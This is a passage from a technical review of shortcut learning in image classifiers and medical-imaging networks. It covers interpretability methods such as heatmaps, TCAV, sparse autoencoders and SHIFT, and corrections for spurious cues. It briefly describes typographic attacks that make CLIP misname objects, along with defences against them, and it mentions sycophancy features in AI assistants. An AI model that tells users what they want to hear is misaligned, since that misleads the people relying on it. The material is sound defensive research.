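Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photos. One was a deep CNN, trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that describes many small patches of a photo, summarises them for each of eight overlapping regions and applies a linear classifier to the result. The two were almost equally good at finding horses. The CNN had an average precision (a score for ranking the right photos first) of 81.6%, and the Fisher vector classifier had 80.5%.

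The CNN's heatmaps highlighted horses and riders, but for many photos the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a small copyright mark. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed the tags in the years that researchers had used the collection as a benchmark.

The researchers checked the heatmaps by editing the photos. When they cut the tag out of a horse photo, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the CNN's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits show that the classifier used the tag, which the heatmaps had only suggested.

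The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. Given a shipwreck on land, it answered "aeroplane".

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models partly to the Fisher vector classifier summarizing each region separately, which makes a mark that always appears in the same corner easy to pick out. PASCAL VOC is also small and not very varied, and only the CNN had already learned about animals from ImageNet. The comparison therefore doesn't show that deep networks are immune to such tags.

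### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

Checking thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, so the researchers developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups. It first computes an LRP heatmap for every photo of a class and shrinks the heatmaps to a common size. Spectral clustering then links similar heatmaps and divides them into groups with many links inside them and few between them.

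The number of groups comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes these links. If the heatmaps formed four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero, so a large jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue suggests four groups. A person then looks at examples from each group to work out what they have in common.

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse photos, SpRAy found four strategies:

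- a horse and its rider
- a source tag in an upright photo
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in a wide photo.

The tag probably appears twice because resizing puts it in different places in portrait and landscape photos. SpRAy groups heatmaps by the location of the relevance, so it may well miss a shortcut whose position varies from photo to photo.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the CNN. This network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photo by repeating its border pixels. In aeroplane photos, the padding was usually plain blue sky, and one group of heatmaps for "aeroplane" concentrated on it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the CNN's output, which showed that the network used it.

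### Pneumonia and the hospital

Shortcuts matter more when the label is a diagnosis. The studies below measure performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana. A CNN trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

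The Indiana score is not unusually low for this network, which had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Its AUC on the combined X-rays was high because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. A network can exploit this difference by giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher pneumonia score. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

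A second CNN, trained to identify the hospital, was correct on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. The images therefore contain information about their source, but the pneumonia network may not have used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

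| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the AUC on patients from the same hospitals, with no such gain in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network learned to use the hospital as a cue. (The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia.)

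Tests at another hospital and the controlled change in the training data therefore did more than heatmaps to reveal this shortcut. Zech and colleagues drew heatmaps for the network that identified the hospital, and some highlighted a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have stopped the network from identifying the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH X-ray were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

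Training at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A CNN could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers discovered that the two used scanners from different manufacturers only when they looked through the images.

### COVID-19 and the marker on the film

Many early systems for detecting COVID-19 were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this set-up in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and negative ones from the NIH collection. Their networks performed well on new X-rays from these sources but lost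 half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

Heatmaps suggested a reason for the failure in new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a method that gradually changes reference images into the X-ray being examined and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way. The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the left-right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

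To test these suggestions, the researchers swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million (13.85 in log odds) for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray, where they tended to be in the positive examples, also raised the odds.

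As another check, DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the lungs, as they should, but they also often added or removed markers and altered the borders. The classifiers' predictions reliably changed on these images.

A test at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. In both of the study's datasets, patients' positions differed in a similar way between positive and negative X-rays, so a network could use this cue at the new hospitals too. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex on X-rays from new hospitals. If one sex has more COVID-19 cases everywhere, relying on sex would improve a network's score at the new hospitals.

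### Age, sex and race

A patient's age or sex affects much of an X-ray, so there may be no single mark for a heatmap to highlight. Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore used probes in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023). They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston, each to predict one of four labels, such as an enlarged heart or no finding. They then trained the probes to predict age, race or sex from each network's features.

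The networks strongly encoded age, race and sex. Their rates of missed disease also differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40. Networks that encoded these attributes more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups. The correlation between the probe's AUC for age and the gap between age groups in the rate of wrong "no finding" reports was 0.82. The corresponding correlation was 0.71 for race and missed fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex and missed collapsed lungs.

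Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove the networks use the attributes, since something else about a network's training could affect both the encoding and the gap. Some stronger evidence comes from training methods that remove demographic information or give more weight to poorly served groups. Several of these methods narrowed the gaps in Boston with little loss of overall performance, although they can change more than the network's use of age or race.

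The improvements often did not carry over to other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of label and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Networks that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest in new hospitals.

### Removing the hospital from the activations

Tissue slides also carry marks of the hospital that made them. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) cites a study by de Jong and colleagues in which all ten pathology networks strongly encoded the medical centre, and their errors were related to it. A later study extended this work to 20 networks and 34 centres.

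In a 2026 experiment described in the review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), Zhang kept a pathology network called UNI fixed and trained an extra step that altered its activations to make the hospital hard to recognise. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

Probing revealed hospital information in the activations, and a classifier could detect the disease nearly as well after most of this information was removed. A classifier trained on the original activations might still have used it. The small loss in performance could come from removing a shortcut or from removing real medical information, because hospitals differ in how severe their patients' diseases are as well as in how they prepare slides. The review therefore recommends changing the suspected cue while keeping the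 clinical content the same, and checking whether the prediction changes.

### Shortcuts learned without labels

UNI is a foundation model, a network that many later systems use as a starting point. Such networks often learn without task labels, as CLIP and SimCLR do. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looks for shortcuts in them. Without a label there is no class score to trace back, so the paper uses BiLRP, which extends LRP by starting from the similarity between a network's representations of two images. BiLRP shows which pairs of regions, one in each image, made the representations similar.

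They first tested PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, on X-rays from the NIH and from the same online collection of COVID-19 cases that DeGrave and colleagues had used. A classifier trained on PubMedCLIP's representations had an average accuracy of 88.6% over the two classes. It classified every NIH X-ray correctly, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients in the online collection who didn't have it. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented two COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both had text on them.

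Ordinary photos gave similar results. CLIP matched two photos of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the researchers put a logo on every truck photo, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. For fish, CLIP, SimCLR and the related method Barlow Twins all responded to the people in the photos and hardly at all to the fish. The BagNets of Brendel and Bethge had also recognised a tench, a fish, by fingers. When the researchers tested only photos with people and balanced the classes, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% with Barlow Twins. A network trained with labels was generally more stable.

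Kauffmann and colleagues trace these shortcuts largely to the training methods. A person in the middle of a photo is usually enough for SimCLR and Barlow Twins to match different crops of the photo. Text or a recognisable face often helps CLIP match a picture to its caption.

Systems built on such a network inherit the flaw, because their classifiers receive only the network's representation of the image. If that representation encodes the angler clearly and the fish faintly, a fish classifier will tend to rely on the angler, and so may any other classifier whose label correlates with the presence of people. Developers may not notice, because their test photos usually contain the same correlation.

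### What a heatmap leaves open

A heatmap shows which parts of the input contributed to a decision, according to the rules used to draw it. Unlike a probe, it starts from the network's own output, so it comes closer to showing which features the network uses. But a feature can contribute to a decision without being needed for it. In the earlier example of a cat photo that gets three points from texture and two from outline, a heatmap would give most of the relevance to the fur, although the outline alone is enough for the decision.

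A heatmap also doesn't show which property of the pixels mattered. Relevance on an elephant's side could come from the skin's texture or colour, or from the contour of a leg. The horse tag was easy to interpret because it is a separate object with no connection to horses. Some shortcut cues have no location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that positive and negative X-rays in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset, differed in sharpness and contrast, which are properties of the whole image.

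Researchers can sometimes recover the property by dividing relevance in another way. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a simple system that detects faulty products by comparing photos of them with photos of intact ones. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, but they also showed some unexplained relevance in the background. The researchers then divided the relevance by level of detail as well as by position, and found that the background relevance came mostly from very fine detail. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photos, which smooths such detail away, the share of defects that the system missed rose from 4% to 26%.

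Researchers could not have predicted this from the original heatmaps, because a heatmap describes a decision on one image under one set of conditions. To find out whether a cue matters elsewhere, they have to change it or test the network where it is absent. They must first recognise the cue in the heatmap, which is harder when they don't know what to look for. Later experiments tested this difficulty using deliberately planted shortcuts.

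## Finding shortcuts in neurons and directions, and switching them off

Hidden layers can separate properties that a heatmap mixes together, because a feature such as stripes may have its own direction wherever it appears in the image. Methods for finding shortcut features in these layers differ mainly in how much the analyst must guess beforehand.

### Testing a concept the analyst names

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) requires the most guessing, because the analyst has to name the suspected concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) start with a set of photos that show the concept, such as stripes, and a set of random photos. They train a linear probe to separate the two sets using one layer's activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction in which the probe's score for "striped" rises fastest.

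The probe shows only that the layer encodes stripes. TCAV then measures how the network's output responds to a small change in that direction. Let $h_k$ be the logit of class $k$, which is the network's score for the class before it converts scores into probabilities, and let $a(x)$ be the layer's activations for photo $x$. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the slope

$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v .$$

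Suppose a layer has two activations and the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8). If the "zebra" logit rises by 2 for each unit of the first activation and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The TCAV score is the share of a class's photos with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|} .$$

Any set of photos yields a direction, even if the photos have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random photos, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. In two standard image networks, stripes passed this test for "zebra", and the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron".

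"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" checked TCAV against a known answer by training four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. The caption was always right for one network and less reliable for the others. Accuracy on photos without captions showed how much each network depended on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely followed this accuracy. Fifty people who saw heatmaps of two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

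A high TCAV score doesn't mean that a concept has a large effect, because the score counts only the sign of each slope. A concept that raises the logit very slightly in every photo gets a score of 1. The direction may also include more than the analyst intended. When the researchers ranked photos of stripes along a direction for "CEO", pinstripes came first. TCAV still gives stronger evidence than a probe that the network uses a concept, but it can't reveal a shortcut nobody has thought to test. This limitation matters in experiments with planted shortcuts.

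### Labelling individual neurons

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tests each neuron in a convolutional layer against a long list of concepts instead of a single guess. It combines several image collections in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each neuron, it marks the places where the activation is in that neuron's top 0.5%, then measures how much they overlap with the labelled regions of each concept, using intersection over union. A neuron counts as a detector of a concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

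This threshold is lenient. If the neuron's regions and the concept's regions have the same total area, only about 8% of each has to overlap with the other. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for neurons that people could interpret, compared with 91% for labels written by people.

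Individual neurons were more interpretable than arbitrary directions. When the researchers randomly rotated this layer's activations, so that each new unit mixed many old ones, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotation loses no information, since a later layer could undo it. A network can therefore encode a concept equally well without any single neuron matching it.

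Network Dissection can only find concepts in its labelled collection, and a shortcut such as a hospital's mark may not be among them. The label it gives a neuron describes when the neuron is active, but not how later layers use its output.

### Splitting a class score into components

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) derive candidate shortcuts from the training photos, then ask a person to judge them. They look for cues that trigger a class even when the object is absent, such as a bird feeder that leads a network to classify a photo as "hummingbird".

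Their main network is a ResNet-50 whose last hidden layer has 2,048 activations. The logit of a class is a weighted sum of these activations plus a constant. For each training photo of a class, the researchers multiply each activation by its weight for that class, which gives a list of 2,048 contributions. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions in which these lists vary most across the photos. If some hummingbird photos contain a feeder and others don't, one of these directions may separate the two groups.

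Let $\psi_k(x)$ be the list of contributions to class $k$ for photo $x$, $\bar\psi_k$ its average over the class's training photos, and $v_l$ the $l$-th direction. The component's contribution to the logit is

$$\alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1}\cdot v_l)\,\big((\psi_k(x)-\bar\psi_k)\cdot v_l\big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\cdot v_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. The full logit is

$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x),$$

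where $c_k$ is the average logit over the class's training photos. The split is exact because the last layer is linear, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a rule for sharing out relevance, as in a heatmap.

To see what a component represents, the researchers started from a grey image and changed it to raise $\alpha_l$ as much as possible within a limit. In an ordinary network this usually produces meaningless noise, so they used a network trained to resist tiny adversarial changes, in which the method produces recognisable pictures. For each class, they made pictures for the 128 components that vary most and kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class.

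For each of the ten components, a machine-learning researcher then looked at the generated picture, the five training photos with the highest values, and heatmaps for all six images. The researcher marked a component as a shortcut if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, the photos consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps were mostly off the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or about 13 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A second person removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 of the 337 marked components, in 233 classes.

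For "hummingbird", one of these components corresponded to a red feeder, which is visible in 15% of the class's training photos. This network and three ordinary ones classified photos of feeders without a hummingbird as "hummingbird", even when a bee, which has its own ImageNet class, was sitting on the feeder. Similarly, graffiti triggered "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves triggered "koala". These errors rarely show up in the ordinary test set because it contains few feeders without hummingbirds.

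An earlier project, Salient ImageNet, examined the five most influential neurons for each class and missed the feeder. On the same network, the top neurons for "hummingbird" responded to similar photos, while the PCA components separated different groups of photos. A PCA component can still mix several cues, and the analysis covers only the last layer.

### Removing a component with SpuFix

Neuhaus and colleagues correct these errors without retraining by removing the positive contributions of the marked components. If $\mathcal{S}_k$ is the set of marked components for class $k$, the SpuFix logit is

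$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in\mathcal{S}_k} \max(\alpha_l(x),0).$$

Suppose the average "hummingbird" logit is 10. For a photo of a bee on a feeder, the absence of the bird contributes −7 and the feeder contributes +5, for a total of 8. If the "bee" logit is 6, the network predicts "hummingbird". SpuFix removes the feeder's +5, which lowers the "hummingbird" logit to 3, so the network predicts "bee". For a photo of a real hummingbird at the feeder, the "hummingbird" logit might drop from 16 to 11, which is still high enough for the right prediction. In a photo where the feeder component contributes −1, SpuFix changes nothing.

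To measure the effect, the researchers collected 75 photos for each of 100 shortcuts, all of which show the cue but not the class object. The score is an AUC, the chance that the network gives a higher class probability to a real photo of the class than to one of these photos. To apply SpuFix to another network, they look for the direction in that network's last hidden layer that varies most closely with the original component.

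| Network | AUC before | AUC with SpuFix | ImageNet accuracy before | Accuracy with SpuFix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a recent CNN | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5, a transformer | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, first trained on a larger ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 0.912 | 0.914 | 88.2% | 88.2% |

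SpuFix improves adversarially trained networks much more than the others. Transferring it to a second adversarially trained ResNet-50 raised the AUC from 0.651 to 0.764, almost as large a gain as in the network where the components were found. In ConvNeXt-L, training on the larger ImageNet helped much more than SpuFix did. The larger collection has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, so those cues no longer predict only "hummingbird" and "koala".

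The AUC is more useful for comparing networks than for estimating how often they make such errors. The researchers included only photos that at least two of four classifiers had misclassified, so the collection is deliberately difficult.

### Searching the neurons with CLIP

An analyst can use a second network to describe a model's components instead of inspecting each one. SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collects the images that activate a neuron most and crops each one to the part responsible. In the ImageNet experiments, it used about 30 patches per neuron. The second network, CLIP, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the neuron.

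CLIP represents text in the same way, so the analyst can type "watermark" and find the neurons whose lists are most similar to the word's. An audit uses two sets of descriptions, one for valid concepts and one for suspected shortcuts. SemanticLens sorts neurons by their similarity to each set and puts those similar to neither in an "unexpected" group for a person to examine. A version of LRP estimates how much each neuron contributes to a class.

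For "ox" in a ResNet-50, valid concepts included curved horns, while the shortcuts included palm trees, carts and Indian people. The neurons for these shortcuts contributed to "ox" decisions, but generated pictures with only one of the three cues rarely scored as high as real photos of oxen (an AUC above 0.98). With all three cues together, the AUC fell to 0.91 and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures, an effect that testing cues one at a time would mostly have missed.

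Dreyer and colleagues also audited a VGG-16 that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photos. They took valid concepts from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to check a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. Some neurons, such as one for a blue-white veil, matched these concepts. Others responded to red skin, blue plasters and measuring scales. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma", and scales contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

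The researchers tried two corrections. They switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the last hidden layer, and separately they retrained the network after removing affected photos and pasting artefacts at random onto others. Both corrections improved accuracy on clean photos, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. Retraining strongly reduced the network's sensitivity to the artefacts, but switching off the neurons barely did. With those neurons off, adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma photos by more than 20 points.

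SemanticLens needs a describing network trained on the subject, and the melanoma audit used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions. The labels can be wrong for features that this network represents poorly. A single neuron can also respond to several unrelated things, and the average of its patches then describes none of them well.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that are easier to interpret than neurons, without a list of concepts. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into feature values $f_i(x)$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from the corresponding directions $v_i$:

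$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i .$$

In the common version, training minimises

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)| .$$

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises large or numerous feature values. Suppose $x$ is (3, 4). With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the autoencoder rebuilds $x$ with the values 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), a single value of 5 rebuilds $x$ exactly, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary with a separate direction for each frequent combination. Another version of the autoencoder keeps only the largest few values and sets the rest to zero.

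The autoencoder learns its features without labels, but a person still has to interpret them, usually by looking at the inputs that activate each one most. A dictionary can have tens of thousands of features, and the activations rebuilt from them never match the originals exactly. Researchers have also used these dictionaries to look for proxy features in AI assistants, including features for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

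### Written words in CLIP

Text in a picture helps CLIP match the picture to a caption, but it becomes a shortcut cue when CLIP has to name the object in a photo. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh and colleagues described CLIP neurons that respond to the same concept in photos, drawings and writing. They also showed that a written word can override the object, which researchers call a typographic attack. For example, CLIP may answer "tiger" if someone writes that word across a photo of something else.

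Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on a small CLIP model, with 49,152 features for each layer of 768 activations. They first set features to a high value and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. One feature moved nearly all the probability to "dragon", but most had little effect or spread it over many words. Of 12,000 features sampled from one layer, 1,322 had a strong enough effect to count as steerable. The autoencoder features could steer CLIP towards about 550 words, compared with about 50 for the layer's own neurons.

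To find features for written words, the researchers compared ordinary ImageNet photos with copies that had a word added. They selected features that were more active on the copies, along with features in similar directions, and switched off all 495. This raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100, a set of typographic attacks, from 63% to 67% on another set, PAINT, and from 54% to 79% on photos of objects with sticky notes. ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that adds a learned token before the class name in CLIP's text input, did slightly better on two of the three sets. With both methods, accuracy on the sticky-note photos reached 88%.

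The same approach hardly worked for backgrounds. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water, accuracy for the worst combination of bird and background rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when the researchers accepted some loss on the other combinations. They suggest that a background spreads through the image and mixes with other features as it passes through the layers.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) look instead for the attention heads that carry information about written words. To find these heads without labels, they train a sparse dictionary with a separate encoder for each head, then compare the images that most activate each feature. The images for an object feature resemble one another, while those for a text feature may show things as different as a shop sign, a book and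 a bottle. Heads whose features have dissimilar images are therefore likely to carry information about text.

In the selected heads, the researchers moved all of the class token's attention from the image patches to the class token itself, so these heads could no longer pass on text written in the patches. The table shows the average accuracy of five CLIP models in naming the object.

| Defence | Ordinary photos | RTA-100 | Sticky notes | PAINT |
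| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Selected heads muted | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Selected heads muted only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The paper's headline gain of up to 46.9 points comes from one model, ViT-H/14, whose accuracy on the sticky-note photos rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. This set has only 171 images, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 39.4 to 54.4 points. The average gain over the five models was 36.8 points on this set and about 15 on the other two. The abstract gives the loss on ordinary photos as no more than 1%, which is true of the average, but the largest model lost 3.3 points. Muting heads only when they were unusually active reduced this loss to 0.4 points.

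The selected heads respond more to how writing looks than to what it means. In the smallest model, scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words (a correlation of 0.98). Switching off these heads should therefore also make CLIP worse at tasks that require reading, though the researchers did not measure this.

### Switching off gender in a profession classifier

In all these corrections, researchers either knew the shortcut or had photos that separated it from the object. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tested a harder case with text. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies of only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession predicted the label equally well, so the training data didn't show which one the classifier was meant to use.

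The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on these activations and estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's output $m$, using the change from setting the feature to zero:

$$\text{effect}_i(x) = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x).$$

Computing each feature's effect separately would take too long, so the researchers approximated the effects with gradients. A person then examined the 67 features with the largest effects, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and switched those off. The researchers call this procedure SHIFT.

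The table shows results on biographies with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about half the time. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy.

| Classifier | Agrees with profession | Agrees with gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
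| Limited to concepts named in advance | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Neurons switched off, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then last layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed most of the classifier's dependence on gender. It worked much better than switching off neurons, even though the neuron method had access to balanced data. The last layer had learned its weights while the gender features were present. Retraining it on the same one-sided data after those features were removed brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced biographies.

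The result depends on a person recognising the gender features and knowing that gender should not matter. It also comes from one small model and an artificially clean shortcut. Later tests suggest that the choice of dictionary matters somewhat and that the computationally intensive search for effects may be avoidable. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general autoencoder with one specialised in rarer concepts, which raised profession accuracy by 1.7%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) selected features by sparse regression on recorded activations, with no interventions at that stage. On three language models, this roughly matched SHIFT with fewer features and less computing time.

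### Retraining only the last layer

Developers may not need to identify any features if they have data in which the shortcut fails. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained a network on ordinary data, then kept all its hidden layers fixed and fitted a new last layer on a small dataset in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label. This greatly improved accuracy on the groups where the network had been least accurate. It also made ImageNet networks rely less on backgrounds and texture.

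In the cow and camel example, the team would collect equal numbers of images of each animal on grass and on sand, run them through the trained network and refit only the last layer. If the new classifier succeeds, the hidden layers must already have encoded the animal, even if the old last layer relied mostly on the background. This agrees with the finding that a probe can decode shape from a texture-biased network. The hidden layers still encode the background too, so retraining the last layer on biased data could bring the shortcut back.

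Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT for cases where no such balanced set exists. Last-layer retraining needs examples that separate the shortcut from the label, but SHIFT can work without them if a person can interpret the features. SHIFT also gives the analyst a list of the features the classifier was using, whereas retraining doesn't identify the shortcut.

### Side effects and backup features

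Ablation gives better evidence than a probe that a network uses a feature, because it removes the feature from the activations and measures the effect on the network's output. If the profession classifier's predictions match gender much less often after someone switches off its gender features, the classifier was using something in those features.

The feature being switched off may not be what its label describes. A neuron that responds to measuring scales may also respond to other straight lines, and switching it off removes both. Setting an activation to zero can also put the network in a state it never reaches on real inputs, so a change in its output may come from general damage. Some researchers use the feature's average value instead, which is usually less disruptive.

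Random ablations show how large these side effects can be. Liu and colleagues muted 20 random sets of heads in each CLIP model, each set the same size as the selected one. In ViT-H/14, muting random heads improved accuracy on images with added text by 7.9 points on average and by 16.5 points at best, compared with 23.3 points for the selected heads. In the smallest model, it lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on average, and one set lowered it by 36 points. Muting the selected heads gave higher accuracy than muting any random set in all five models, though in the largest model by only 0.2 points. When they extended the method to Gemma-3, a vision-language model, muting random heads worked as well as muting the selected ones on two of the three sets of attacks.

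An ablation can also have too little effect because other features carry the same information. Suppose two neurons respond to red skin and the network answers "not melanoma" if either is active. Switching off one changes nothing, although the network uses both. Such redundancy may explain why removing 40 neurons from the melanoma network left it so sensitive to a red tint, though the audit may also have missed neurons that respond to red. Dreyer and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, made the neurons of one network more redundant. With a sparse autoencoder, part of a feature may remain in the reconstruction error, which is the portion of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. This error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations in the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used.

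A null result is therefore ambiguous. When Liu and colleagues switched off the heads they had identified as carrying text in InternVL3.5, another vision-language model, the number of correct answers changed by at most 3 out of 3,166. The model may not use these heads to answer, other heads may carry the same text, or the method may have picked the wrong heads, since its selection varied between training runs. Changing the input after the ablation tests more directly whether the network still depends on the shortcut. In the melanoma network, the red tint showed that the shortcut remained, which accuracy on clean photos had not revealed.

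## Blind tests of detection methods on planted shortcuts

A heatmap can uncover an unsuspected shortcut, as it did with the tag on the horse photos. Such successes don't show how often a method fails, because shortcuts that everyone missed go unreported. To measure failures, researchers plant a shortcut by training one network to rely on an artefact they chose and another to ignore it. They then check whether a method, or a person using it, can tell which network relies on the artefact without being told what it is.

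### A tag, a stripe and a blur

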